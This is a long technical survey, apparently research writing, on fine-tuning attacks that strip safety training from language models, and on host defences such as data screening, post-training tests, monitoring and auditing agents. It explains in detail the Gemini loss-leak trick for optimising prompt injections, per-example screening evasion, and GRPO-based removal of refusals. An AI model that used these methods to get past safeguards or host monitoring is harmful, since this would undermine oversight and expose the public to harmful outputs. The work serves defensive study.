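Every combination of model and dataset became substantially more harmful, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, the Llama model answered 73% of the requests after four epochs on Dolly with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests between two runs that most papers would treat as identical. The score can also change when researchers test the same model twice, because a model that samples its answers may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

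A spread of nine points is much smaller than the 87-point effect of ten harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is about as large as the fall from 31.8% to 23.0% over five epochs of training on Alpaca, so that fall may be noise. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level as training continued, and they cite earlier work that also conflicts with Qi and colleagues on this point. The effect of the learning rate is better supported because it appeared at all four batch sizes, with gaps of 16 to 23 points.

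In the variant with the extra 50 checkpoints, Fraser and colleagues tested whether the training process itself reduces safety. They kept the questions from the two datasets but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own, then trained the model on those. The model lost much less safety than it had when trained on the original answers. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes the weights less. The content of the data appears to matter more than the training process itself.

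### Later tests of the settings

Several later studies varied the training settings on other models, mostly using data with no harmful content. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) used Dolly examples selected for their effect on safety. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the paper suggests a conservative rate as a simple mitigation. Harmfulness tended to peak at batch sizes of 10 to 20 and with 50 to 100 examples.

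*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also found less damage at lower learning rates. The researchers divided Dolly into five subsets by predicted risk and trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on each one. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the riskiest subset produced an attack success rate of 13.9%, far lower than at higher learning rates.

A low learning rate doesn't always help. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training that was meant to make models safer but made them less safe. None of the learning rates tested, from 2 × 10⁻⁴ down to 10⁻⁵, produced a net improvement in safety. The damage persisted when the researchers replaced LoRA with full-parameter training at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

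A low learning rate is even less promising as a defense against an attacker who can submit harmful data. The 2024 Llama-2 run used a learning rate below the range where *Benign Samples Matter!* found the plateau, and it still removed most refusals. Fixing a moderate rate mainly protects customers from accidentally damaging their own models.

The choice of optimizer seems to matter less than the learning rate. *TamperBench* (2026) searched for the strongest LoRA attack, first with AdamW alone and then with SGD and AdaFactor as further options. The wider search found nothing stronger, and the best attacks still used AdamW. They scored about 0.63 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful answers from 0 to 1. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the score to about 0.7, with a similar effect on general ability. For models without special defences, a host therefore gives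 up little security by letting customers choose the optimizer. This may not apply to defended models, because some of their safeguards depend on the attacker's settings.

### The same attack on GPT-4

In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a more capable model would be harder to break. They had early access to GPT-4 fine-tuning as part of a red-teaming effort with OpenAI, and they too could set only the number of epochs. Their training set had 340 harmful examples, with answers written by a weaker open model whose refusals had already been removed.

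GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test prompts (6.8%) before fine-tuning and 56 (94.9%) after. One of the researchers labelled the answers without knowing which model had written them, and counted partially harmful answers as harmful. This standard is looser than Qi and colleagues' score of 5, so the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable. The test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts. On 16 harder requests, the fine-tuned model complied with ten immediately and with the other six only after further prompting.

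After fine-tuning, GPT-4 kept its general ability and did not drop to the level of the weaker model that had written the training answers. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its scores on three other reasoning and exam benchmarks fell by between two and three points.

Zhan and colleagues estimated the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the prompts. OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 training, so they guessed its price at about $63. In a smaller test, about 30 examples gave a success rate close to 100%, though more of the answers were only partially harmful.

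### What has changed since 2023

The OpenAI models in these experiments are retired, but open models still have the same underlying weakness. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on ten harmful examples raised the attack success rate above 70% on all three benchmarks for Google's Gemma-2-2B and to 72–79% for Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful examples may not be necessary. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports success rates above 52% after full-parameter training on 100 ordinary examples, even when the researchers selected the examples in a way that reduced the damage.

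After Zhan and colleagues disclosed their results, OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts, but the researchers' training examples still passed the filter. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023) reports that by December 2023, the filter on GPT-4 fine-tuning was blocking the paper's openly harmful datasets. The filter still accepted datasets with no harmful content, and fine-tuning on these raised GPT-4's mean harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5.

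By 2025 the results had changed again. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's service, the resulting models were on average less harmful than the original. According to the job log, OpenAI had tested a model against its usage policies before enabling it, and the company later warned the researchers that their test prompts had broken its terms of service. The researchers could not tell which safeguards had caused the drop in harmfulness, or whether these acted during training or when the model answered.

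Llama-2 is also long out of date, but Meta cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Anyone who has a copy can still run the 2023 attack by Qi and colleagues unchanged.

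## Checks by the host on training data and finished models

A host can reject the training file, refuse to release the finished model, or cut off the customer after seeing how they use it. In 2023, OpenAI's API accepted harmful training examples from Qi and colleagues, who saw no check triggered. OpenAI and Microsoft now document checks at all three stages.

### Before training and before release

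Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks Microsoft runs when customers fine-tune GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Before training starts, Microsoft scores the customer's data in four categories of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories.

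If the data pass, Microsoft trains the model and tests it before the customer can deploy it. An automated system holds simulated conversations with the model and scores the answers in the same four categories. If the rate of harmful answers is too high, Microsoft withholds the model and again tells the customer which categories were involved. The customer pays nothing for a job that fails either check.

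Microsoft sets both thresholds, and customers cannot change them, even if they have arranged their own content filters for the deployed model. The guide does not give the values. Microsoft logs only whether it judged a model deployable. This protects customers' data but leaves no record of the test answers if the model later causes problems.

Microsoft introduced these checks in May 2024, when it opened GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public. On the company's blog, AliciaFrame (2024) gave two reasons for them in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements*. Customers worried about removing a model's safeguards by accident, and Microsoft wanted to stop bad actors from doing it on purpose. Testing the finished model helps with both, because it measures what the model does regardless of what the customer intended. An honest customer needs the failure message to fix the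 data, but an attacker who receives the message also learns from it.

OpenAI's process has the same two stages. It rejects a training file if the file contains too many examples that violate its usage policies or is meant to make the model produce outputs that do, according to a rejection message a customer quoted in *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on the company's developer forum. After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, each with its own pass threshold, and blocks the model if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. Several categories subdivide hate, sexual content and self-harm. Others cover subjects not named in Microsoft's four categories, such as propaganda and advice on committing illicit acts.

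### Monitoring, bans and withdrawal

Once the model is in use, the host handles every prompt and answer. Microsoft runs classifiers on both and looks for patterns over time, such as how often a customer's traffic contains harmful content and whether the customer keeps trying to get around refusals. A second review follows, usually by software and sometimes by an employee. If this review confirms the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can normally explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can end the customer's access if the abuse is severe or repeated. It prohibits the same uses for fine-tuned models as for the originals.

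Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Those with highly confidential data can apply for an exemption from human review, but Microsoft acknowledges that it may then detect abuse less accurately.

According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organization that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email, and if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to the model. OpenAI can also block one end user of a customer's product without blocking the customer. At present it may apply these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

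OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to self-serve fine-tuning, so a fine-tuning customer can learn little from these rules. OpenAI has described its monitoring of fine-tuned models only in general terms, though it warned Fraser and colleagues about their test prompts.

The host can also withdraw a model. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it can do so sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so if a base model proved too easy to fine-tune for harmful uses, OpenAI could disable every fine-tuned version at once, including harmful ones it had never identified.

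### What the host has to hold

All of these checks are steps in a service, and each one works only while the host controls something the attacker needs.

| Check | What the host must control | What happens with full weight access |
|---|---|---|
| Data screening | The training file, before training starts | The attacker trains on a private machine and shows the file to nobody |
| Post-training check | The finished model, before the customer can use it | The attacker has the model as soon as training ends |
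| Monitoring | The prompts and answers | The attacker runs the model privately |
| Account ban | The only way to reach the model | The attacker needs no account |
| Withdrawal | Every working copy | The attacker's copy keeps working |

A developer could publish its screening software with the weights, but an attacker would have no reason to run it. An attacker who uses a hosted API has to get past each check in turn. Monitoring can catch a model that passed the checks on its training data and on the finished model, but only after it has begun answering requests.

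### Harm that no single example contains

Studies published in 2025, among them *Jailbreak-Tuning*, got harmful fine-tunes past the checks of several large providers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Screening has a basic limit if it judges each example alone. Suppose a host gives every example x a harm score s(x), counts the examples that score above a threshold τ, and accepts the file if there are no more than m of them:

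Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) > τ] ≤ m

If the harm lies only in what the examples teach together, every example can score as low as ordinary data. The sum is then zero however many examples the file contains, so reducing m to zero changes nothing. The host could reject the file by setting τ low enough, but would then reject many harmless files as well. The ten obedience examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023 were an early case of such a file.

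In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) ran OpenAI's public moderation model on the datasets for eight known fine-tuning attacks. It flagged nothing in most of them. The two datasets with the most flagged examples both drew on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset from Nvidia. The moderation model flags 10.75% of HelpSteer, including a passage about why people fear death. In one of those two attack datasets, 1% of the examples were adversarial, and the moderation model flagged none of those adversarial examples. A stricter limit on flagged examples would have rejected HelpSteer before it rejected most of the attacks.

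Tests of the finished model have a similar weakness, because a fixed set of prompts measures behaviour only on prompts of that kind. Several of the models that Egler and colleagues trained looked fairly safe on a standard test and complied with harmful requests only when the requests took the form used in training. A tester who has seen the training data is much more likely to find that form.

### An agent that audits the whole job

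Egler and colleagues therefore gave one auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, access to everything the host holds. The model worked as an agent, choosing each next step itself. They did not use the larger Claude Opus 4, because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material.

The agent could read single training examples or ask for a summary of the whole dataset, which another model produced in chunks so that every line was read. It could put the same question to the original and fine-tuned models and compare their answers. It could also run Qi and colleagues' 330 harmful instructions, as written or adapted to an attack it suspected. It could write and run Python code. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the host would block any job that scored at or above a chosen threshold.

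The researchers trained 13 models through OpenAI's API, using versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight were attacks:

- two tied the model's compliance to particular standing instructions;
- two concealed harmful content in a code;
- one mixed a small share of adversarial examples into ordinary data;
- one used insecure computer code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects;
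- one used insecure code with a trigger phrase;
- one used number sequences written by a model that was already misaligned.

The other five were benign jobs, chosen partly because they were hard to judge. They used Alpaca, HelpSteer, a dataset on proteins and disease, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of benign jobs per set. The table shows the share of attack audits that the agent flagged at a given false-alarm rate.

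| What the agent could use | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions, standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions, adapted test | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 4.2% | 59.5% |
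| The same, plus summaries and Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Reading the training data helped more than any other single tool, and adapting the test to the data helped more than running the standard version. With the full set of tools, the agent detected every attack at least some of the time. It could often explain the attack, and it worked out both codes from the training examples. It had the most trouble with the number sequences, where the data contains no visible sign of harm.

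A single benign audit can greatly change the detection rates in the 1% column, because one false alarm in 100 is already 1%. With the full set of tools, a threshold high enough to remove that false alarm would cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The set without Python probably scores low at 1% for a similar reason, since it does almost as well as the full set at 5%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. If the true rate were 3%, 100 independent audits would still produce at most one false alarm about a fifth of the time. The benign audits covered only five jobs, so they give less information than audits of 100 different jobs would.

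Even a true false-positive rate of 1% would produce many false alarms for a large host. Suppose a host runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are malicious. An auditor with these rates would flag about 56 of the malicious jobs and 999 of the others, so only about one flagged job in 19 would be an attack. The host could not simply ban every flagged user. It would need people, or a more reliable second audit, to review about a thousand jobs.

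The protection from detection depends on what the host does next. If the host only rejects the job, the attacker can submit another. With an independent 56.2% chance of detection each time, at least one of three attempts would go undetected about 82% of the time. If the host confirms the first detection and closes the account, the attacker's chance falls to about 44%. OpenAI no longer accepts fine-tuning jobs from new organizations, so a closed account there is also harder to replace.

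Repeating the audit reduces false alarms. Egler and colleagues had a second agent read the reports of ten separate audits and then investigate further. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the models, this method detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A single audit of this kind cost about $1 and the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120, so ten audits and a review would probably add around a tenth to the cost of a job, which a host could afford.

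Some of the false alarms involved models whose safeguards had weakened. The Kashmiri model did sometimes answer harmful requests, though not very coherently, and earlier work had already shown that Alpaca weakens refusals. A host has to decide whether to block a model when the customer damaged its safeguards by accident. Microsoft's stated reasons for its checks suggest that Microsoft would block it, while the study counts such a block as an error. Other high scores look more like misjudgements. For example, the agent rated the protein model as risky because it mistook the training data for false medical information.

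Egler and colleagues don't consider the auditing agent ready for production, since attackers would still often evade it. They expect some attackers to design datasets that confuse or mislead it, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

### Detection methods from 2026

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a later method for checking finished models, which uses a trained add-on to make a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. The researchers tested it on nine models they had built to behave normally in plain text but answer harmful requests in code. The add-on had not been trained on anything resembling these attacks. With it attached, they asked each model a fixed set of direct questions and reduced the answers to the five behaviours that seemed most likely to be real. At least one of the five described the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time, and the method succeeded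 at least once on seven of the nine models.

That 57.8% is the share of attempts in which one of five guesses was right about a model known to be malicious. Egler and colleagues' 56.2% measures something different, although the two figures are close. A host would also need to know how often the add-on reports bad behaviour in a harmless model.

*CANARY* (2026) looks for traces of harmful training in a model's hidden states, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. According to the paper, these traces appear before the model's answers become visibly harmful. Checking for them would help most when only 1% to 5% of the training examples are bad, because tests of the answers tend to find nothing at that level. The method needs no labelled examples of harmful training. This method and the introspection add-on both require access to the model's internals, so the host of a closed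 model can use them but a customer cannot.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) needs no such access. It compares a fine-tuned model's answers with those of its base version to find biased content planted in a particular task. In tests on more than 200 models, it raised few false alarms on clean ones. But it missed most of the poisoned models when the researchers left the affected task off the list of tasks to examine. Like Egler and colleagues, they also found it hard to tell the effects of poisoning from those of benign fine-tuning.

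### What stricter checks cost honest customers

Two complaints on OpenAI's developer forum appear to describe false alarms. In one, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed OpenAI's safety test. The training data paired questions about analysing data with the steps of the analysis. The customer then repeated an earlier job whose model had passed, using the same dataset, seed and settings, and this time the model failed. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence, which suggests a fault in the check. Nobody in the thread explains the fault, and the description of the dataset is the customer's own.

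The customer in *Fine-tuning blocked* failed the first check. OpenAI rejected the training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, although it had accepted the same file for training GPT-3.5. The customer had run every example through OpenAI's public moderation model at a very strict threshold, and none was flagged. If this is accurate, OpenAI was screening files with something other than that model. The rejection could have been a false alarm, or OpenAI could have judged the file as a whole, which can lead to rejection even when each example passes individually.

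Microsoft doesn't charge for failed jobs, but an honest customer whose job is rejected may have spent weeks preparing the data, or may have a product that depends on regular retraining. Explaining each rejection in more detail would save honest customers time, but it would also reveal more to attackers about what the host looks for.

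## Gemini's tuning API: the reported loss as a source of information

The checks in the previous section look for harmful training data, a harmful finished model or harmful use of that model. All three can miss an attacker who wants only the training loss, which a fine-tuning service usually reports during a job so that customers can see whether the training is working. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used the losses reported by Google's Gemini API to strengthen attacks on the original Gemini models.

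### What the loss reveals when the weights barely move

An update changes each weight by the learning rate times its gradient. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴⁵, a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 changes by 2 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which leaves it effectively unchanged. The service still reports a loss, and because the weights have hardly changed, that loss measures how likely the original model is to give the supplied answer to the supplied prompt. The customer writes both the prompt and the answer, so they can measure this likelihood for any text.

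An attacker learns much less from a model's ordinary answers. Suppose an attacker wants a particular answer, and rewording the prompt raises its probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a few dozen attempts, the model will almost certainly give its usual answer to both versions, so the attacker sees no improvement. But the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 11.5 to 6.9. An automated attack can use such differences to find small improvements and build on them. Some hosts had already made such attacks harder by returning only a few token probabilities with a model's answers, or none. The fine-tuning API gave customers another way to get similar information.

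Anyone who has the weights can compute the loss directly, without running a fine-tuning job or showing the text to a host. They can also compute how the loss responds to changes in the input, which the API does not report. The leak therefore matters only for closed models. Labunets and colleagues computed the loss directly in a side experiment on Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open models.

### How good the signal was

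The Gemini API let customers set the learning rate itself, along with the batch size and the number of epochs. It accepted learning rates down to about 10⁻⁴⁵, close to the smallest positive number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent, so Google had probably not set a minimum.

Labunets and colleagues trained on the same data at learning rates between 10⁻⁴⁵ and 10⁻¹³, and the API reported identical losses each time. The update rule predicts this, since with an optimizer such as Adam, a thousand updates at 10⁻¹³ could move a weight by only about 10⁻¹⁰.

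The API reported the mean loss of the examples in each step, according to Google's reference page. At a batch size of 1, that is the loss of a single example.

Google did not document how it calculated the loss, so the researchers compared it with the average log-probabilities that Vertex AI, Google's platform for businesses, returned for the model's own answers. Those log-probabilities would not have been enough for the attack, which needs the probability of an answer the model would not normally give. The reported loss appeared to include an extra amount that depended on the prompt. This hardly mattered for long answers, where the two measures were almost perfectly correlated, but the reported loss was noisier for short ones. Among ten variants of a prompt, the one with the lowest reported loss was usually one of the best few. The correlation test used only ten questions and assumed that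 both services ran the same model, but the attack's success is better evidence that the reported loss was useful.

### Stronger prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read for a user, such as an email or a web page. If the model obeys the planted text, it may give the user a false summary or, if it can use tools, send private data to the attacker.

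Labunets and colleagues tested 40 such cases from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark published by Meta. They kept the benchmark's handwritten planted instructions and used the reported losses to choose text to add around them. GPT-4o judged the results. The researchers made the benchmark's scoring questions stricter because the originals could count an answer as a successful attack even when it warned the user about the planted instruction.

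They also ran a control that used random numbers in place of the losses and left everything else the same.

| Model | Original instructions | Extra text, random numbers | Extra text, reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |

The attack raised the success rate by almost 40 points on each model, but only about 21 of those points, or about eight of the 40 cases, came from the information in the losses. The rest came from adding text more or less at random and keeping the best result, as the control did using random numbers in place of the losses. For each case, the researchers reported the highest score among all the versions they tried, which favours both kinds of extra text over the original instructions. It should not favour the real losses over the random numbers, since the control had just as many tries.

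The attack succeeded least often when the planted instruction sent users to a fake password-reset page, working about 20% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Instructions to misreport what a piece of code does worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 40% on 1.5 Flash. In every other category, the success rate was above 60% on both models.

Google's tests had suggested that automated attacks of this general kind were weak. In its report on Gemini 1.5, an attack with internal access and 15 million queries succeeded at most 9% of the time. But Google was looking for text that would work across many cases, which is harder than producing new text for each case, as Labunets and colleagues did.

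### Cost, and transfer to other models

Each case took 90 fine-tuning jobs. Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time, so the only expense was querying the models to score the results, which came to less than $10 for the whole study. The attack took about 15 hours per case on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash. It would be more expensive if the host charged for training, but 90 jobs is not many for an attacker with a valuable target.

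An attacker could develop the text on a model that can be fine-tuned and then use it against one that cannot. The text also worked on Gemini models other than the one it was developed on, but the losses contributed much less to its success there. Text developed on 1.5 Flash succeeded 60.5% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 55.5% for the random control. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 89.0% and 85.5%. Text developed on 1.0 Pro kept more of its advantage, succeeding 56.0% of the time on 1.5 Flash, compared with 45.0% for the control. Much of the information in the losses seems to be specific to the model that produced them, so a host can probably protect its most important models to some extent by not offering them for fine-tuning.

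Random additions were enough to break 2.0 Flash in most cases, without using the leaked loss. The researchers suggest that the model may be better at following instructions, including planted ones.

### Google's narrower settings

Labunets and colleagues reported the problem to Google on 18 November 2024, and Google restricted the settings in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate from about 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻³ and the minimum batch size from 1 to 4. Google described the first change as "capping the learning rate", but the new limit is a minimum.

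The two limits work in different ways. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, training changes the model, so later losses no longer measure the original. At a batch size of 4, each reported number is the mean of four losses:

reported loss = (l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄) / 4

A customer who sees only the mean loss cannot tell which of the four examples raised or lowered it. Neither limit removes the signal, because any loss a service reports reveals something about the model being trained.

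The limits do not protect against the attacks in earlier sections, where the customer wants the model to change. A high minimum learning rate may make accidental damage more likely, since it rules out the low rates that tend to preserve refusals when the data is harmless. If Gemini's setting worked as a plain learning rate, the new minimum equaled the rate at which Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama-2's refusals with LoRA. A host that wants to prevent both problems needs a minimum and a maximum, which restricts honest customers to the rates between them.

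### What the limits cost and what they leave open

Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting the settings will work as a general defence, because honest customers need them too. The right learning rate depends on the size of the dataset, and a low rate often makes training more stable. Customers also need detailed losses to tell whether a job is going well. The researchers argue that fine-tuning is expensive to offer, so a host would find it hard to justify making it less useful.

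A minimum learning rate stops the attack only if it is high enough to rule out some of the low rates that honest customers may want. A host could forbid rates below 10⁻¹³ without hurting anyone, but that would not stop the attack, which works as long as the weights barely change during one job. Google's minimum of 10⁻³ was probably high enough to exclude some rates that honest customers may want.

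Other defences also have gaps. Google shuffled the training examples before reporting the losses, but always in the same way for a given number of examples. Labunets and colleagues expect that a new random order for every job would slow an attacker but not stop the attack. Keeping the loss formula secret did not help much either, since the attack worked without the researchers knowing the full formula. Screening the training data is difficult because a planted instruction may contain nothing harmful. An instruction to report the wrong output for a piece of code, for instance, looks much like ordinary training data.

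The paper describes the jobs as indistinguishable from benign ones. That seems too pessimistic for the settings the researchers used, because it is odd for a customer to repeatedly pay or queue for training at a learning rate too low to change the model. A host could look for this pattern without restricting other customers. An attacker who used the lowest learning rate that honest customers use would be harder to spot.

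The method can measure the loss on any prompt and answer, so it could also guide other automated attacks, including attempts to get past a model's refusals. The idea applies beyond Google, since other services reported losses and accepted very small learning rates, although OpenAI had begun rejecting learning-rate multipliers below 10⁻⁵ by about January 2025.

### Gemini tuning in late 2026

The Gemini API stopped offering fine-tuning a month or two after the new limits took effect. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025), the deprecation of Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025 left the API with no tunable model. Google said it planned to bring fine-tuning back to the API and meanwhile directed customers to Vertex AI, whose tuning service is now part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform.

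Customers of that platform can tune several recent models. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced general availability of supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Reinforcement fine-tuning of 3.5 Flash has been in public preview since June. Google released four Gemini 4 models in October and November without announcing tuning for any of them, so customers apparently cannot tune its newest models. Gemini 2.0 Flash is no longer available, and it is unclear whether customers can still tune any Gemini 2.5 model.

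The platform gives customers less control over training than the old API did.

| | Gemini API before April 2025 | Gemini API from April 2025 | Enterprise platform in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | At least about 10⁻⁴⁵ | At least 10⁻³ | Multiplier on Google's recommended rate; no minimum stated |
| Batch size | At least 1 | At least 4 | Google chooses |
| Reported loss | Mean for each step | Mean for each step | Loss at each training step, documented for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

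Google's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists three hyperparameters: the number of epochs, the learning-rate multiplier and the adapter size, which affects how many parameters the job trains. Google lets customers set the batch size or an exact learning rate only when they tune open models.

The service probably still reports losses for Gemini 3 models. Google's tuning guide describes a training loss for each step, which customers can follow while the job runs, and a validation loss for those who supply a second dataset. The only model named in its list of metrics is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google discontinued in June, but the guide's main example uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the list may be out of date.

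Whether the leak still exists depends largely on the batch size Google chooses and the smallest multiplier its servers accept, neither of which Google publishes. Vertex AI accepted multipliers as small as 10⁻⁴⁵ when Labunets and colleagues first tested it, but authorization errors prevented them from checking again in April 2025. If Google has since set a sensible minimum, or averages the loss over large batches, the reported losses would be much less useful to an attacker.

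## Reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini: the customer supplies a grader

In the supervised attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the training file contained the answers the attacker wanted the model to learn. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies only prompts and a grader. The grader scores the model's answers, and the model learns from those scores. OpenAI offered this method only for o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem in text before it answers. An attacker does not need harmful answers to train on, but the host can see what the grader rewards and what the model writes during training.

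### Prompts and graders

Each line of the training file contains a prompt and anything else the grader needs, such as a correct value to compare with the model's answer. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the file can hold up to 50,000 examples, and the customer must also supply a test file of up to 1,000. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples.

OpenAI offers these types of grader:

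| Grader | How it scores an answer |
|---|---|
| String check | Compares the answer with a reference text, for example for an exact match |
| Text similarity | Measures how close the answer is to a reference text, using one of 11 metrics |
| Python code | Runs a script that the customer wrote |
| Scoring model | Has another model give a number, by default from 0 to 1, following the customer's instructions |
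| Labelling model | Has another model pick a label from the customer's list, some of which count as passes |
| Combination | Applies a formula to the scores of several graders |

The labelling model appears on OpenAI's reference page only as part of a combination of graders. In the guide's main example, o4-mini learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security. A string check tests whether the verdict is correct, and a scoring model rates the explanation. Each counts for half of the score, so an answer with the correct verdict and an explanation rated 0.5 would score 0.75.

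A scoring model can score almost any quality its instructions describe, so it is the most flexible of these graders. It may also be the easiest for a host to review, because the customer writes the instructions in ordinary language.

A reinforcement job shares some settings with a supervised job and adds a compute multiplier, above 0.00001 and at most 10, which scales how much computing the service uses to explore possible answers. The customer can also set the number of steps between evaluations and the number of evaluation samples the model generates, each at least 1, and can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. No setting directly controls how many answers the model writes for each prompt, though the compute multiplier probably affects it.

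### How scores become updates

For every prompt, OpenAI samples several answers, runs the grader on them and applies what it calls a policy-gradient update. It does not publish the exact algorithm, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used open example of such an update.

The model writes K answers to the same prompt, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_K. GRPO then compares each reward with the others in the group. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, give the formula for the result, called the advantage:

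Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ is the mean of the K rewards and σ is their standard deviation. In its simplest form, the loss for the group is

loss = −(1/K) Σᵢ Aᵢ log p(yᵢ)

where p(yᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to answer yᵢ. Reducing this loss makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. The supervised loss is the same expression with a single supplied answer and an advantage fixed at 1. Most versions of GRPO also limit the size of each update and add a penalty for moving away from the original model.

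Suppose four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so the successful answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four receive the same reward, whether 0 or 1, no answer differs from the mean and the formula would divide zero by zero. To avoid this, *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai et al., 2026) adds a small constant to the standard deviation. Every advantage is then 0, and the rewards from that prompt produce no update.

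This is consistent with OpenAI's advice that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot learn it through reinforcement fine-tuning. But a very low success rate can be enough. If a model complies with a harmful prompt 1% of the time, a group of four answers has about a 4% chance of including a compliant one. Across 64 such prompts, with four answers each, the chance of at least one compliant answer is about 92%. Training then makes compliance more likely, so later groups contain more successes to learn from.

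If the grader gives partial credit, the model can learn even when its success rate on a pass-or-fail test is 0%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 produce practically the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. The model can therefore start learning from an answer that is only slightly less evasive than the rest.

### Why reward suits an attacker

Reward amplifies what a model already does occasionally, so it is well suited to reversing safety training, which makes compliance rare but not impossible.

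Reinforcement fine-tuning also removes the need to supply harmful answers. For supervised training, the attacker has to write them or get them from another model, as Zhan and colleagues did. In reinforcement training, the target model writes the answers itself, so they can be as good as that model can make them. Fraser and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on a model's own answers should also change the weights less, which would help the attacker preserve the model's general ability.

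Reward is much less useful for teaching a model something it never gets right. An attacker who wants the model to master a dangerous subject would need it to succeed at least sometimes, and would need a grader that can recognise a correct answer. If the attacker instead wants the model to stop refusing, the grader only has to recognise compliance.

### How little data the attack needs

*Fight Fire with Fire* (2025), an early study of harmful GRPO training, reported that one to five prompts were enough to move models from refusing to giving detailed harmful answers. The models' harm scores rose from 0–2 to 7–9 on the study's 0-to-10 scale.

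In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different numbers of harmful prompts without answers. The attack success rate was 89.1% with 10 prompts, 96.9% with 64 and 98.2% with 314.

Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft trained 15 open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters on a single prompt, a fairly mild request for disinformation. They tuned the learning rate and the penalty for each model family and stopped training early. To avoid counting ruined models as successes, they multiplied each attack success rate by the share of general ability the model kept. This adjusted rate averaged 79% with one prompt and 81% with a larger set. Two methods that edit the weights directly averaged 69% and 58%, though they could not run the second on every model. They did not compare their method with supervised training.

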